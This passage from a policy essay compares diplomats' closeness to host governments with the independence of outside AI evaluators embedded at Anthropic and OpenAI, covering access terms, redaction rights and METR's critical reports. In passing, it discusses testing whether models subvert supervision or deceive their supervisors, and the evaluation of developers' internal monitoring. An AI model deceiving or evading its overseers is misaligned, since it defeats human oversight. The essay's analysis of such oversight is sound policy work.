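Parsons described the same bias in his oral history, saying that British diplomats in Iraq in the 1950s had tended to "accentuate the positive" because Britain had so much at stake there. At a lunch in Ankara in January 1958, he asked the British ambassador to Iraq when he expected his "young officers' revolution". The ambassador lost his temper and told him that the Iraqi economy was booming. Army officers overthrew the monarchy six months later. Parsons could see that high stakes had distorted a colleague's judgement, but twenty years later he was himself too optimistic about the Shah.

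Keeping developers at a distance would therefore remove only some of the pressure on an AI oversight body. CAISI, for example, would still belong to a department whose job includes promoting American industry.

### Forgotten successes and false accusations

Governments hold inquiries when embassies fail, so the record exaggerates how often close embassies get things wrong. Devlin and Jervis made this point about their own work. They wrote that researchers would have to compare Iran with similar countries where the United States had good opposition contacts to learn whether a lack of them usually harms reporting. Researchers would also have to study false alarms, when analysts expected a government to fall and it survived. Devlin and Jervis suspected that many people who were right about the Shah in 1978 simply disliked him and had wrongly predicted his fall before.

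Accurate reports from friendly capitals usually stay secret, but leaks have revealed some. Kim Darroch's cables from Washington were candid. In July 2009 the American ambassador to Tunisia, then a friendly state, described the country in a cable as a police state whose leaders had lost touch with the people. WikiLeaks published the cable in late 2010, and protesters drove Tunisia's president from power a few weeks later. These cases show that an embassy can report candidly while on good terms with its host, though they don't show how often embassies do.

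Accusations of excessive sympathy can also do more harm than the sympathy itself. During the Second World War, American diplomats later known as the China Hands, including John Service and John Paton Davies, reported that China's Nationalist government was corrupt and losing support, and that the Communists were likely to become more powerful. Service had met some of the Communists at their headquarters in Yan'an. In 1945 the American ambassador, Patrick Hurley, resigned and accused career diplomats of siding with the Communists. After the Communists won the civil war in 1949, politicians blamed the China Hands, who had predicted the result. The State Department dismissed Service in 1951 and Davies in 1954. Service got his job back only after the Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 1957.

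The critics were partly right. Service had been too hopeful about the Communists' interest in democracy, perhaps because of what they chose to show him. But he and his colleagues were right about who was gaining strength, which mattered most to American policy. Their critics treated their sympathy as proof that their facts were wrong. Any diplomat who watched these careers end had a reason to avoid unwelcome predictions, which is the danger Anthony Lake warned about.

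In 1971, Nixon complained in private that every ambassador who went to India fell under its influence. His ambassador there, Kenneth Keating, had supported Blood's account of the killings in East Pakistan. Keating did sympathise with India, which opposed Pakistan's crackdown, but his reports of the killings were accurate. An AI developer could similarly dismiss the findings of an evaluator who talks to its unhappy employees as those employees' grievances.

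## Does keeping other sources cost access?

Anthony Parsons avoided the Shah's opponents because he expected to lose his access if he met them, and he never found out whether he was right. Four American ambassadors, in Chile, Kenya, Russia and Syria, openly met their host governments' critics and learned how it affected their access. We can't tell from these cases how often such contacts cause trouble, because people remember these four partly for the trouble they had, and uneventful meetings with opposition leaders seldom get written about. Much of the evidence also comes from the ambassadors themselves, who had reputations to defend.

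### Harry Barnes in Chile

When Barnes arrived in Santiago in November 1985, General Augusto Pinochet had ruled Chile for twelve years. The previous ambassador, James Theberge, had stayed friendly with the military government and kept away from Gabriel Valdés, the leading opposition politician. Barnes visited Valdés within weeks, which shocked the government. Charlotte Roe, a political officer at the embassy, described the change in ADST's *Chile's 1988 Plebiscite and the End of Pinochet's Dictatorship* (2014), which draws on an American archive of interviews with diplomats.

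Barnes annoyed Pinochet by praising human rights when he presented his credentials, and ministers would not give him appointments. In his ADST interview, he recalled that he went to see opposition leaders instead, and that this "seemed to be enough to break the logjam". Ministers then began to receive him. He did not explain why, but they may not have wanted the embassy to hear only from their opponents.

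Pinochet remained hostile. He called Ambassador Barnes "Dirty Harry" and refused to meet him, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Embassy names residency for former Ambassador Harry G. Barnes* (2023). The Nation's *The American Ambassador Who Helped Stop a Coup in Chile* adds that Pinochet barred Barnes from the presidential palace and considered expelling him. The two met at a trade fair, where protocol required Barnes to walk beside the president. But Barnes could see almost everyone else he wanted to, including the finance and interior ministers and the heads of the air force and the national police.

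Barnes's contacts proved most valuable in October 1988, when Chileans voted on whether Pinochet should rule for another eight years. A few days before the vote, the head of a non-partisan voter registration campaign came to Barnes's house. The general commanding the Santiago garrison, a family friend of hers, had told her that troops might go onto the streets on polling day. Barnes consulted the leader of the campaign against Pinochet, who took the report very seriously. The State Department then summoned the Chilean ambassador and warned him against disrupting the vote.

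The warning came from a general inside the regime and reached the embassy through a civic leader who trusted Barnes, though Roe remembered a different route. Barnes was never sure that the general had been right, but his secret cables from the time, which The Nation describes, also warned that Pinochet planned to use violence to stay in power. After Pinochet lost, the air force commander told Barnes that he had torn up a draft proclamation reimposing martial law. Pinochet would probably not have told an ambassador about the plan, even one on better terms with him.

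### Smith Hempstone in Kenya

Hempstone, a conservative journalist, became ambassador to Kenya in December 1989. He spent his first months following President Daniel arap Moi to agricultural shows and graduation ceremonies. Moi disliked it when Hempstone began to meet the opposition. Hempstone told ADST that he justified the meetings by reminding Moi of the embarrassing American failure in Iran.

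In 1990, Hempstone invited opposition leaders and government officials to the same Fourth of July party, where judges laughed with people they had sent to jail. That week the government arrested the leaders of a new opposition movement. Hempstone sheltered a human rights lawyer in the embassy and later escorted him to his plane. The foreign minister accused Hempstone of dealing drugs and running the opposition, and parliament voted unanimously for his recall. According to The Independent, he was also twice threatened with assassination and regularly carried a gun.

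Moi still saw Hempstone when it mattered. In 1992 the United States began an operation to fly food to Somalia from Kenya, and Moi cancelled it because nobody had properly asked him. Hempstone telephoned Moi, went to see him with the American commander, and persuaded him to let the flights start.

Some of the people Hempstone met were treated worse than he was. By his account, the police questioned everyone he met, sometimes roughly, and held an innkeeper for most of a day only because Hempstone had stayed at the inn. The attorney general gave him a list of the visits that detained opposition leaders had received, and lost his job two days later.

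Hempstone told the interviewer that Kenya gained money from good relations with the United States. American aid was about $80 million a year before Washington began to cut it. The Daily Nation's *US envoys the bulldozers and doormats* recounts that Kenya's main donors met in Paris in late 1991 and agreed to stop new funding until Moi allowed other parties and dealt with corruption. Moi legalised opposition parties that December. Hempstone also had steady support from the German and Scandinavian embassies, and the White House publicly backed him after the vote in parliament.

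Hempstone's own government was less tolerant when he disagreed with it. After a magazine published his cable warning against sending troops to Somalia, Defence Secretary Dick Cheney attacked him on television. Washington also turned down seven requests from him to travel there.

### Michael McFaul in Russia

McFaul had helped design President Obama's "reset", a policy of closer cooperation with Russia, before he became ambassador in January 2012. On 17 January he and a visiting superior, William Burns, met opposition politicians and activists at the embassy. The two Americans had met Russian officials the day before, according to The Moscow Times' *Opposition Leaders Brief McFaul* (2012). McFaul (2018) recalled in *The smear that killed the 'reset'* that the two embassy sessions lasted an hour each and that the Americans mostly listened. He learned little beyond how optimistic the activists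 were.

State television filmed the guests and accused them of collecting money and instructions. *US Ambassador in Russia Under Fire, Again* (Felgenhauer, 2012) reports that the ethics committee of the Duma, the lower house of parliament, censured the deputies who had attended. For the next two years, state media used footage of the meeting to portray McFaul as an organiser of revolution.

Contact with the opposition does not explain this campaign well. Obama had met Russian opposition leaders in Moscow in 2009, and the United States and Russia signed a major arms treaty the following year. By January 2012, however, large crowds were protesting against a falsified election, and Vladimir Putin was running for president. A Kremlin campaign specialist told McFaul that anti-American propaganda had won Putin several percentage points. On the day of the embassy meeting, a television commentator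 spent his whole programme attacking McFaul's past writings in detail, so the Kremlin had probably already chosen its target. Burns, the senior American at the meeting, hardly appeared in the coverage.

The Carnegie Endowment's *The McFaul Experience* (2014) judged that McFaul's time as ambassador never fully recovered from this start, although he made contacts high in the Russian government. Deputies from Putin's party met him in May 2012. Days later, he accused Russia in a lecture of having bribed the president of Kyrgyzstan, and a senior deputy said McFaul had lost influence in Moscow, so his outspokenness caused some of the damage. In Ioffe's interview *Dosvedanie to All That*, McFaul pointed out that Russia was still cooperating on Afghan supply routes and the removal of Syria's chemical weapons. Russia banned him from the country in 2014, but in retaliation for sanctions over Ukraine,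 as he explained in the Carnegie Council's *From Cold War to Hot Peace* (2018).

### Robert Ford in Syria

In July 2011 the Syrian army surrounded Hama, where huge crowds were protesting against President Bashar al-Assad. Robert Ford, the U.S. ambassador, expected violence at the next demonstration and knew that Washington would ask who had started it. He could not have answered from Damascus, so he drove to Hama, as he explained in The Syrian Observer's *Former U.S. Envoy Robert Ford*.

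Ford learned there that the protesters had their own security, a unified command and an agency that helped families. The embassy had not known how organised they were. The government was blaming "armed gangs" for the unrest, but Ford reported seeing no sign of them at the street barricades he passed, according to WBUR's *Syrian Protesters Attack U.S. Embassy* (2011).

The Syrian government responded by summoning Ford and the French ambassador, who had also gone to Hama, and four days after the trip crowds attacked both embassies. The Associated Press (2011) reported that the authorities told the two ambassadors not to leave the capital without permission. The Washington Diplomat's *US Envoy Becomes Unlikely American Voice in Damascus* reports that new travel restrictions also applied to other foreign diplomats. Ford still kept visiting cities under siege, according to MPR News' *US pulls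 envoy out of Syria over security concerns* (2011). Washington withdrew him in October because of threats to his safety, and suspended the embassy's work the following February. Syria was sliding into civil war by then, so the embassy might have closed even if Ford had not gone to Hama that July.

Ford has acknowledged that his visit to Hama also encouraged some protesters to expect American troops, even though he told people there that none would come. An overseer could similarly mislead a developer's employees if its interest in their complaints made them think it could protect their jobs.

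### What seems to have protected access

*A Diplomat's Handbook for Democracy Development Support*, by the former Canadian ambassador Jeremy Kinsman and the policy analyst Kurt Bassuener, describes many cases of diplomats working with civil society. It lists backing from home and solidarity between embassies among a diplomat's main assets. The four ambassadors had these to different degrees.

| | Chile | Kenya | Russia | Syria |
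|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the host stood to lose | Foreign investment and loans | Aid | Some cooperation, but an American enemy was useful at home | Little, since it was fighting for survival |
| Kind of contact | Open and regular | Open and regular | Open, under a standing policy | Open and repeated, including an unauthorised trip to Hama |
| Other embassies | Several compared notes and coordinated | Germany, Scandinavia and the main donors helped | Some diplomats were wary of McFaul | France took part |
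| Backing from home | Arranged in advance | Strong on Kenya | Strong, including from Obama | Strong, but only afterwards |
| Access to the government | Good, except to Pinochet | Strained but usable | Damaged but usable | Mostly lost |

All four ambassadors met their hosts' critics openly and had their own government's support, so neither factor can explain why they fared so differently. How much each host stood to lose is a better explanation. Pinochet's ministers wanted foreign money and Moi wanted aid, whereas Putin gained votes from the quarrel and Assad had little left to protect. But Barnes and Hempstone also had the most help from other embassies, and four cases are too few to tell whether that help or the hosts' interests made the difference.

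Embassies sometimes leave awkward contacts to junior staff so that the ambassador can stay on good terms with ministers. None of the four relied on this. Theberge's embassy in Chile came closest, since a junior political officer got to know most of the democratic parties while the ambassador kept his distance. This gave Barnes contacts to build on. But junior staff can keep contacts going only if their superiors want them to. Theberge had strongly discouraged staff from seeing the democratic socialists, so contact with them was weaker.

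### How AI developers have treated critics

There is little public evidence about AI developers, and the clearest cases of lost access involve individual users rather than official evaluators. In January 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Reid Southen, a film artist, published evidence in IEEE Spectrum that the image generator Midjourney could reproduce scenes from copyrighted films. Midjourney had banned Southen's account during the investigation, then banned two more he opened to finish it.

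In August 2021 Facebook, now Meta, closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform. The company said that their browser extension collected data without permission and that a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to act. A commission official replied that the settlement did not prevent it from making exceptions for good-faith research.

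In November 2024 a group of artists who were testing OpenAI's unreleased video model Sora let the public use it, in protest at what they considered unpaid publicity work. Within hours, OpenAI suspended access for everyone in the testing programme. The leak gave OpenAI a reason to do so apart from the artists' criticism. Facebook could also point to a rule, so neither case clearly shows punishment for criticism, but both show that a company can often find a legitimate reason to remove a critic.

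Several critics have kept their access. Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic had Apollo test Claude Sonnet 4.5 later the same year. METR criticised Anthropic's 2025 sabotage assessment and was working inside the company by the following March. After METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let a METR staff member spend three weeks testing its internal monitoring.

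These examples are encouraging, but Apollo and METR were mostly criticising models and documents that the developers had shown them. A developer might react differently to an evaluator that had approached the developer's unhappy employees. The employees might also suffer for it, as the people Hempstone met did. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, and one says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI denies punishing anyone for speaking out.

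Outsiders would also struggle to notice if a developer punished an evaluator. Brundage and colleagues explain that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can influence the timing and scope of an assessment. A developer could shorten the next review or never arrange one, and nobody outside would know why. Evaluators who hold back criticism also give developers no reason to retaliate. METR has admitted that concern about future invitations affected its drafting, which suggests that this happens at least a little. The 2024 dispute over unreleased models doesn't show whether developers punish criticism, because there was no sign that they were responding to any.

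### Which protections an oversight body could have

Legal powers and control over markets are the closest equivalent to Kenya's need for aid. The EU AI Office has the most leverage, since the Commission can fine developers and restrict sales in a market they want to keep. The UK AI Security Institute offers developers expert testing and some credibility, which they would miss less than the EU market. Private evaluators also offer credibility, which the six companies that have promised to hire outside auditors now need more. But a developer will probably care least about an evaluator's goodwill when it has something very damaging to hide, as Assad's government did. An overseer that depends on being useful could therefore lose access during the incident it most needs to examine.

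Any oversight body could now make it routine to speak to employees, outside researchers and users during every evaluation of every developer, and announce that it does so. Meeting a developer's critics would then not imply that the developer was under suspicion. McFaul's experience shows that a host can still misrepresent a routine meeting if it wants a quarrel, but the overseer could at least show that it treated every developer alike. It should publish the practice but keep the names secret, because Hempstone's openness did nothing to protect the Kenyans he met.

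A larger body could also divide the work as embassies do, with some staff dealing with the developer's managers and others with outside sources. If a manager asked who had complained, the first group could then honestly say they didn't know. Only three people were at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and a team that small cannot easily divide the work this way.

Support from above is much less certain. Barnes told Secretary of State George Shultz about his plans and built support in Congress before he left for Chile. This helped in 1986, when Senator Jesse Helms flew to Santiago to berate him for attending the funeral of a young man who had been burned to death after a demonstration. The head of an oversight body could likewise ask ministers in advance what they would do if a developer complained. CAISI has no permanent director and belongs to a department that promotes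 industry, so it could not count on being promised support.

Private evaluators and independent researchers have no government behind them, but legal protections could partly make up for that. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended protection for whistleblowers and safe harbours for outside evaluators, meaning promises not to punish good-faith research. Brundage and colleagues would give safe harbours only to auditors who follow established good practice. Depending on its terms, a safe harbour might have saved Southen's account, but it would not oblige a developer to invite a critical evaluator back.

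Oversight bodies could do more by acting together. Suppose a developer would gain 3 units of reputation by shutting out a critical evaluator, and would lose 1 unit for each oversight body that publicly objected. If only the excluded evaluator objects, the developer gains 2 units overall and shuts it out. If four other bodies are sure to object as well, the developer would lose 5 units to gain 3. If each of the four has a probability q of objecting, the expected loss is 1 + 4q, which is greater than 3 when q is above one half. The numbers are invented, but they show that a joint promise to object can deter exclusion even if the developer doubts that every body will keep it.

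The other bodies would not have to withdraw, and doing so would reduce scrutiny of the developer. They could instead each report the exclusion in their next publication and refuse to take over the excluded evaluator's work. The refusal matters most, because a developer that can quickly find a respected replacement may lose almost no credibility. It is also the hardest promise to keep, since evaluators compete for access and would be tempted to fill the vacancy.

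A developer might respond to a joint protest by shutting everyone out, much as Syria restricted even diplomats who had not gone to Hama. The group would be safer if it included a body that the developer cannot exclude. The EU AI Office has already asked developers how much access they give outside evaluators, and it could ask why an evaluator's access ended.

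## The terms on which evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The independence of private evaluators depends heavily on the agreements they sign with developers. Before September 2026, evaluators worked inside developers only on visits of a few days or weeks. That month Dario Amodei proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. On 12 September Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI.

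Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which it named in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). On 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six METR staff working in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment.

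A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside OpenAI: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies models' internal workings.

### What each agreement offers

Apollo and Transluce have described the restrictions on their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* goes through the pilot's terms one by one, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main terms of Apollo's pilot. The table compares both sets of terms with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

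| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Meant to be ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Models and records | "Employee-like" access, including internal tools | At first, selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many transcripts |
| Employees | Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to speak directly to staff | Free discussion only with staff OpenAI has approved | The published terms do not mention interviews |
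| Redaction | Anthropic can remove some sensitive material | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential material, but not merely because it is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | Anthropic cannot veto conclusions | Employees' statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results on models that only OpenAI uses |

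METR's work at OpenAI is deep but narrow. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest-ever run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run and question saved versions of the model. The two organisations also have a preliminary agreement for another test of OpenAI's internal monitoring.

Goodfire is closer to a supplier. Its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may be useful to OpenAI, but an oversight body should not treat Goodfire as an outside check in the way it treats the other three.

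None of the OpenAI agreements clearly provides what Altman promised, and Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. In September, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators needed access equivalent to an employee's. It said that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. Seven weeks later Apollo settled for less, accepting what its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access".

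Accepting a poor offer is not a sign of clientitis, since the alternative may have been no access at all. It would be more worrying if Apollo began to describe narrow access as sufficient, but so far it has said that such access is insufficient.

### Talking to employees

Of Apollo's terms, those on contact with OpenAI employees matter most for clientitis. Apollo can talk freely with staff on a list that OpenAI approves. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

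This rule worsens selection, because the developer chooses the people who explain its records. It also makes Apollo a poor place to take a complaint, because an employee who is not on the list and suspects that managers are hiding a problem cannot discuss it with Apollo without those managers learning of the contact. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October, one of them allegedly over his communications with METR, has probably made employees more reluctant to take that risk.

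Apollo can publish a claim it hears from an approved researcher only if OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal confirmation that the claim is true, or if Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose a researcher mentions that OpenAI switched off one of its monitors for a weekend. Apollo might be able to confirm this from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest to it and Apollo cannot find proof, Apollo has to leave the claim out, but it can tell readers that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions.

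OpenAI has a reasonable case for a rule like this, since employees can be wrong and an evaluator that published office rumours would deserve little trust. OpenAI's refusal also isn't always final, because Apollo can look for independent proof. But it can look only in the records that OpenAI lets it see.

Asking for an attestation also reveals to OpenAI what Apollo has heard. If only a few people on the approved list knew about the monitor, OpenAI might work out who mentioned it. Apollo might then decide not to ask, to protect its source, and readers would see neither the claim nor any refusal to confirm it. Under these terms, employees would have good reason not to share the private worries that Charnock and colleagues hoped embedded evaluators would hear.

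Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Reading those messages would help an evaluator learn what to ask about without any employee having to risk approaching it.

### What evaluators can publish

Redaction rights of some kind are hard to avoid, because an evaluator with deep access will see trade secrets and details that could help someone attack the developer's systems. Attackers can also target evaluators. METR's *Updates* records that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

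The effect of a redaction right depends on its breadth. A right to remove trade secrets leaves most findings intact, but a right to remove anything "non-public", as in Transluce's agreement, could cover nearly everything that an evaluator went inside to learn. Apollo's terms are better in that OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But OpenAI can still remove confidential evidence behind such a finding, which makes the criticism easy to dismiss.

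A more serious restriction is that Transluce may publish results only about models that OpenAI has released, although it will examine at least one internal-only model, including its raw reasoning. The risks of using unreleased models internally were the main argument for putting evaluators inside developers. If Transluce found that a released model behaves well and an unreleased one deceives its supervisors, it could publish only the first finding, so its published results would be selective even if they were all true.

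Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the board would still learn of unfavorable results. Transluce can also appeal to the committee about redactions or access, after first trying its contact at OpenAI and then the company's executives, and it can raise concerns with the committee directly. It can therefore bypass managers who might want to suppress a finding. However, the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, so appeals reach only people whom the company controls or answers to.

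Transluce's most useful safeguard is its promise to publish a record of the access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. In El Salvador, officials could present a failed visit to El Mozote as a lack of evidence because the public did not know how little the embassy's officers had seen. A record of refusals makes such a misunderstanding less likely. It also gives OpenAI a reason to agree to requests, since a refusal will look bad. But it does not help with records that Transluce doesn't know to ask for.

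Apollo has a similar right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". These rights reduce the harm from selection, though the developer can still select. They may also reduce self-censorship a little, because an evaluator that has agreed in advance to list its restrictions does not have to decide after a friendly visit whether to complain about them.

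### Staff, length of stay and money

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who works on site, and it can screen them for security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. These grounds are sensible and narrower than a host government's right to refuse an ambassador without explanation. But a developer could treat a history of criticism as a conflict of interest. Transluce might also avoid proposing anyone OpenAI seemed likely to reject, in which case the team would lose its most sceptical members without OpenAI refusing anybody.

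A shorter stay makes evaluators less likely to adopt a company's outlook but more likely to censor themselves to secure further access. Six weeks is too short for most people to adopt that outlook. But Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, and they have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore be writing its report at about the time it is negotiating with OpenAI over that assessment. This gives it a strong incentive to censor itself, whether or not it does so.

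METR's ongoing arrangement at Anthropic should reduce that pressure, provided METR believes it will last. But it also increases the risk that METR's staff will come to think like their hosts, as some of the New York Fed's examiners seem to have done. Six people who spend months working at Anthropic, using its tools and talking to its staff, will learn a great deal, but they may stop noticing things an outsider would find odd.

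Money is less of a problem than access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and lends it devices and desks. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though developers give it access and free use of their models. By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments within six months. An evaluator with that much money can offend a developer without endangering its finances, but it cannot buy access from a developer that no longer wants to work with it.

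Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. Accenture already earns its income by helping businesses and governments use AI. With so much money in embedded evaluation, it will need developers to keep accepting its evaluators, which gives it a commercial reason to be agreeable. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

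### OpenAI's defence and Apollo's complaint

OpenAI defended its programme as a first step. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, choosing those that mattered most for testing important safety claims. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors could ask to speak to employees outside the approved list.

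The point about standards is only partly right. The industry has not agreed on any, as Anthropic also noted in September, but evaluators and researchers had published a list of minimum conditions two months before OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI had something to start from. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with choosing capable evaluators when nobody was forcing it to. He also notes that it presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

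By early December, Apollo had complained that even the agreed work had shrunk. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might not be able to reach a definite result.

Apollo's original task was to assess four claims: that training had not encouraged models to subvert their supervision, that strong tests could not provoke them to do so, that they had not tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Records from one part of one model's training could provide some evidence about the first claim but very little about what models had done in internal use.

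A clean result would then mean little. Suppose there is a 20% chance that training encouraged subversion somewhere, that the problem is equally likely to be in any of ten parts, and that Apollo examines one part and would certainly find the problem if it were there. If Apollo finds nothing, the chance of a problem falls only to 0.18/0.98, or about 18%. Real training does not divide so neatly, but a thorough look at a small part of it cannot provide much reassurance about the rest.

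Apollo made this complaint about its host in public less than three weeks after announcing the pilot, with most of the four months still to run. That is some evidence against self-censorship, and it suggests that the right to discuss restrictions has practical value. OpenAI's response will show whether an evaluator can use that right without losing future work.

### METR's reports on Anthropic

METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November 2026. They are the best available test of whether an evaluator that works closely with a developer can still criticise it. METR saw a great deal of private information during the assessment that led to the reports. Much of that work probably took place before the embedded team started in October, so the reports show what METR does under a broad redaction right, but not yet how embedding staff at Anthropic affects it.

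One report assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and they attributed most of the increase to AI's help. This matters because developers that use AI to build better AI could make dangerous models faster than anyone can prepare for them.

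The other report reviewed Anthropic's public statement on the same subject from August, which acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. METR could compare this with the private version of the document. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

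METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, but it made the result sound further from the threshold than the company's own analysis did. Only someone with access to both versions could have noticed, so an inside evaluator is well placed to expose this kind of selective wording.

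METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's review may or may not have influenced the decision.

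In May, METR (2026) had already criticised its host, concluding that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the company, namely its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field of research.

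Anthropic planned to correct that report, so METR published two reviews, one of the original and one that accounted for the planned changes. It advised readers to rely on the review of the original. This is a good habit for an embedded evaluator, because otherwise a developer can quietly fix a document before publication, and readers will see neither the mistake nor the criticism of it.

The redactions in November were much more extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

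That reason is plausible, and publishing a guide to faster AI research could itself be dangerous. But the more AI speeds up a developer's research, the more valuable the evidence is to competitors and the stronger the case for hiding it, so readers are likely to see the least evidence in the most serious cases.

METR added that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Outsiders therefore need to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. If METR's staff had come to share Anthropic's outlook, they might interpret ambiguous evidence as Anthropic does, and no outsider could check their interpretation against the evidence. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic to work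 with it as an evaluator.

The two reports are strong evidence that METR does not simply repeat what its host would like to hear. They give less assurance about METR's conclusion that the risk was low, because a sympathetic evaluator and a strict one might both have reached it.

### Is METR independent enough?

SE Gyges, who writes an AI newsletter, attacked METR's independence in September, shortly after Amodei named METR as an example of an evaluator that could verify developers' promises. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it was not, because METR was too close to Anthropic and had too few staff, and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it. Gyges thought that presenting METR as a meaningful check looked like an attempt to evade oversight.

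METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosted some developers' staff. Gyges praised this candour but compared METR with an accounting firm, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. By that standard, Gyges argued, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

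METR does not seem to have replied to Gyges directly. In an older statement, quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR conceded part of the argument, saying it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". Its priority was to develop the science of evaluation for others to use. At the time, its work with developers consisted of informal pilots, and Amodei has since given it a much larger role. Two days after Gyges's essay, Anthropic partly answered the broader worry in its announcement about Accenture, insisting that embedded evaluators did not reduce the company's own responsibility for safety.

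Gyges's point about authority is the strongest. METR cannot make Anthropic hand over a document or act on a finding. Its list of model evaluations shows how much it relies on consent. All 12 reports on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were partnerships with a developer, and the only three without company involvement covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent for embedding evaluators, but a bank cannot send its supervisors away.

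The social ties are also a concern, though they show only that METR's staff might be biased. Gyges wrote before the November reports, which are evidence against the claim that METR cannot meaningfully check Anthropic. METR corrected a public statement that outsiders could not test. It has also reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports five times since October 2025, and Anthropic kept inviting it back after critical reviews. A public oversight body could reasonably treat METR as a very well-placed source, but would be unwise to let it substitute for a regulator.

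### How the agreements compare with proposed standards

OpenAI could have used the minimum conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that sets standards for outside evaluation. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the forum's open letter of 18 September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, who signed in a personal capacity. Transluce later accepted terms well below those in the letter.

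| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control and no other significant business with the developer | METR takes no payment; Accenture's case depends on its other business with Anthropic | Transluce takes no payment and controls its report, subject to redaction; Goodfire fits poorly |
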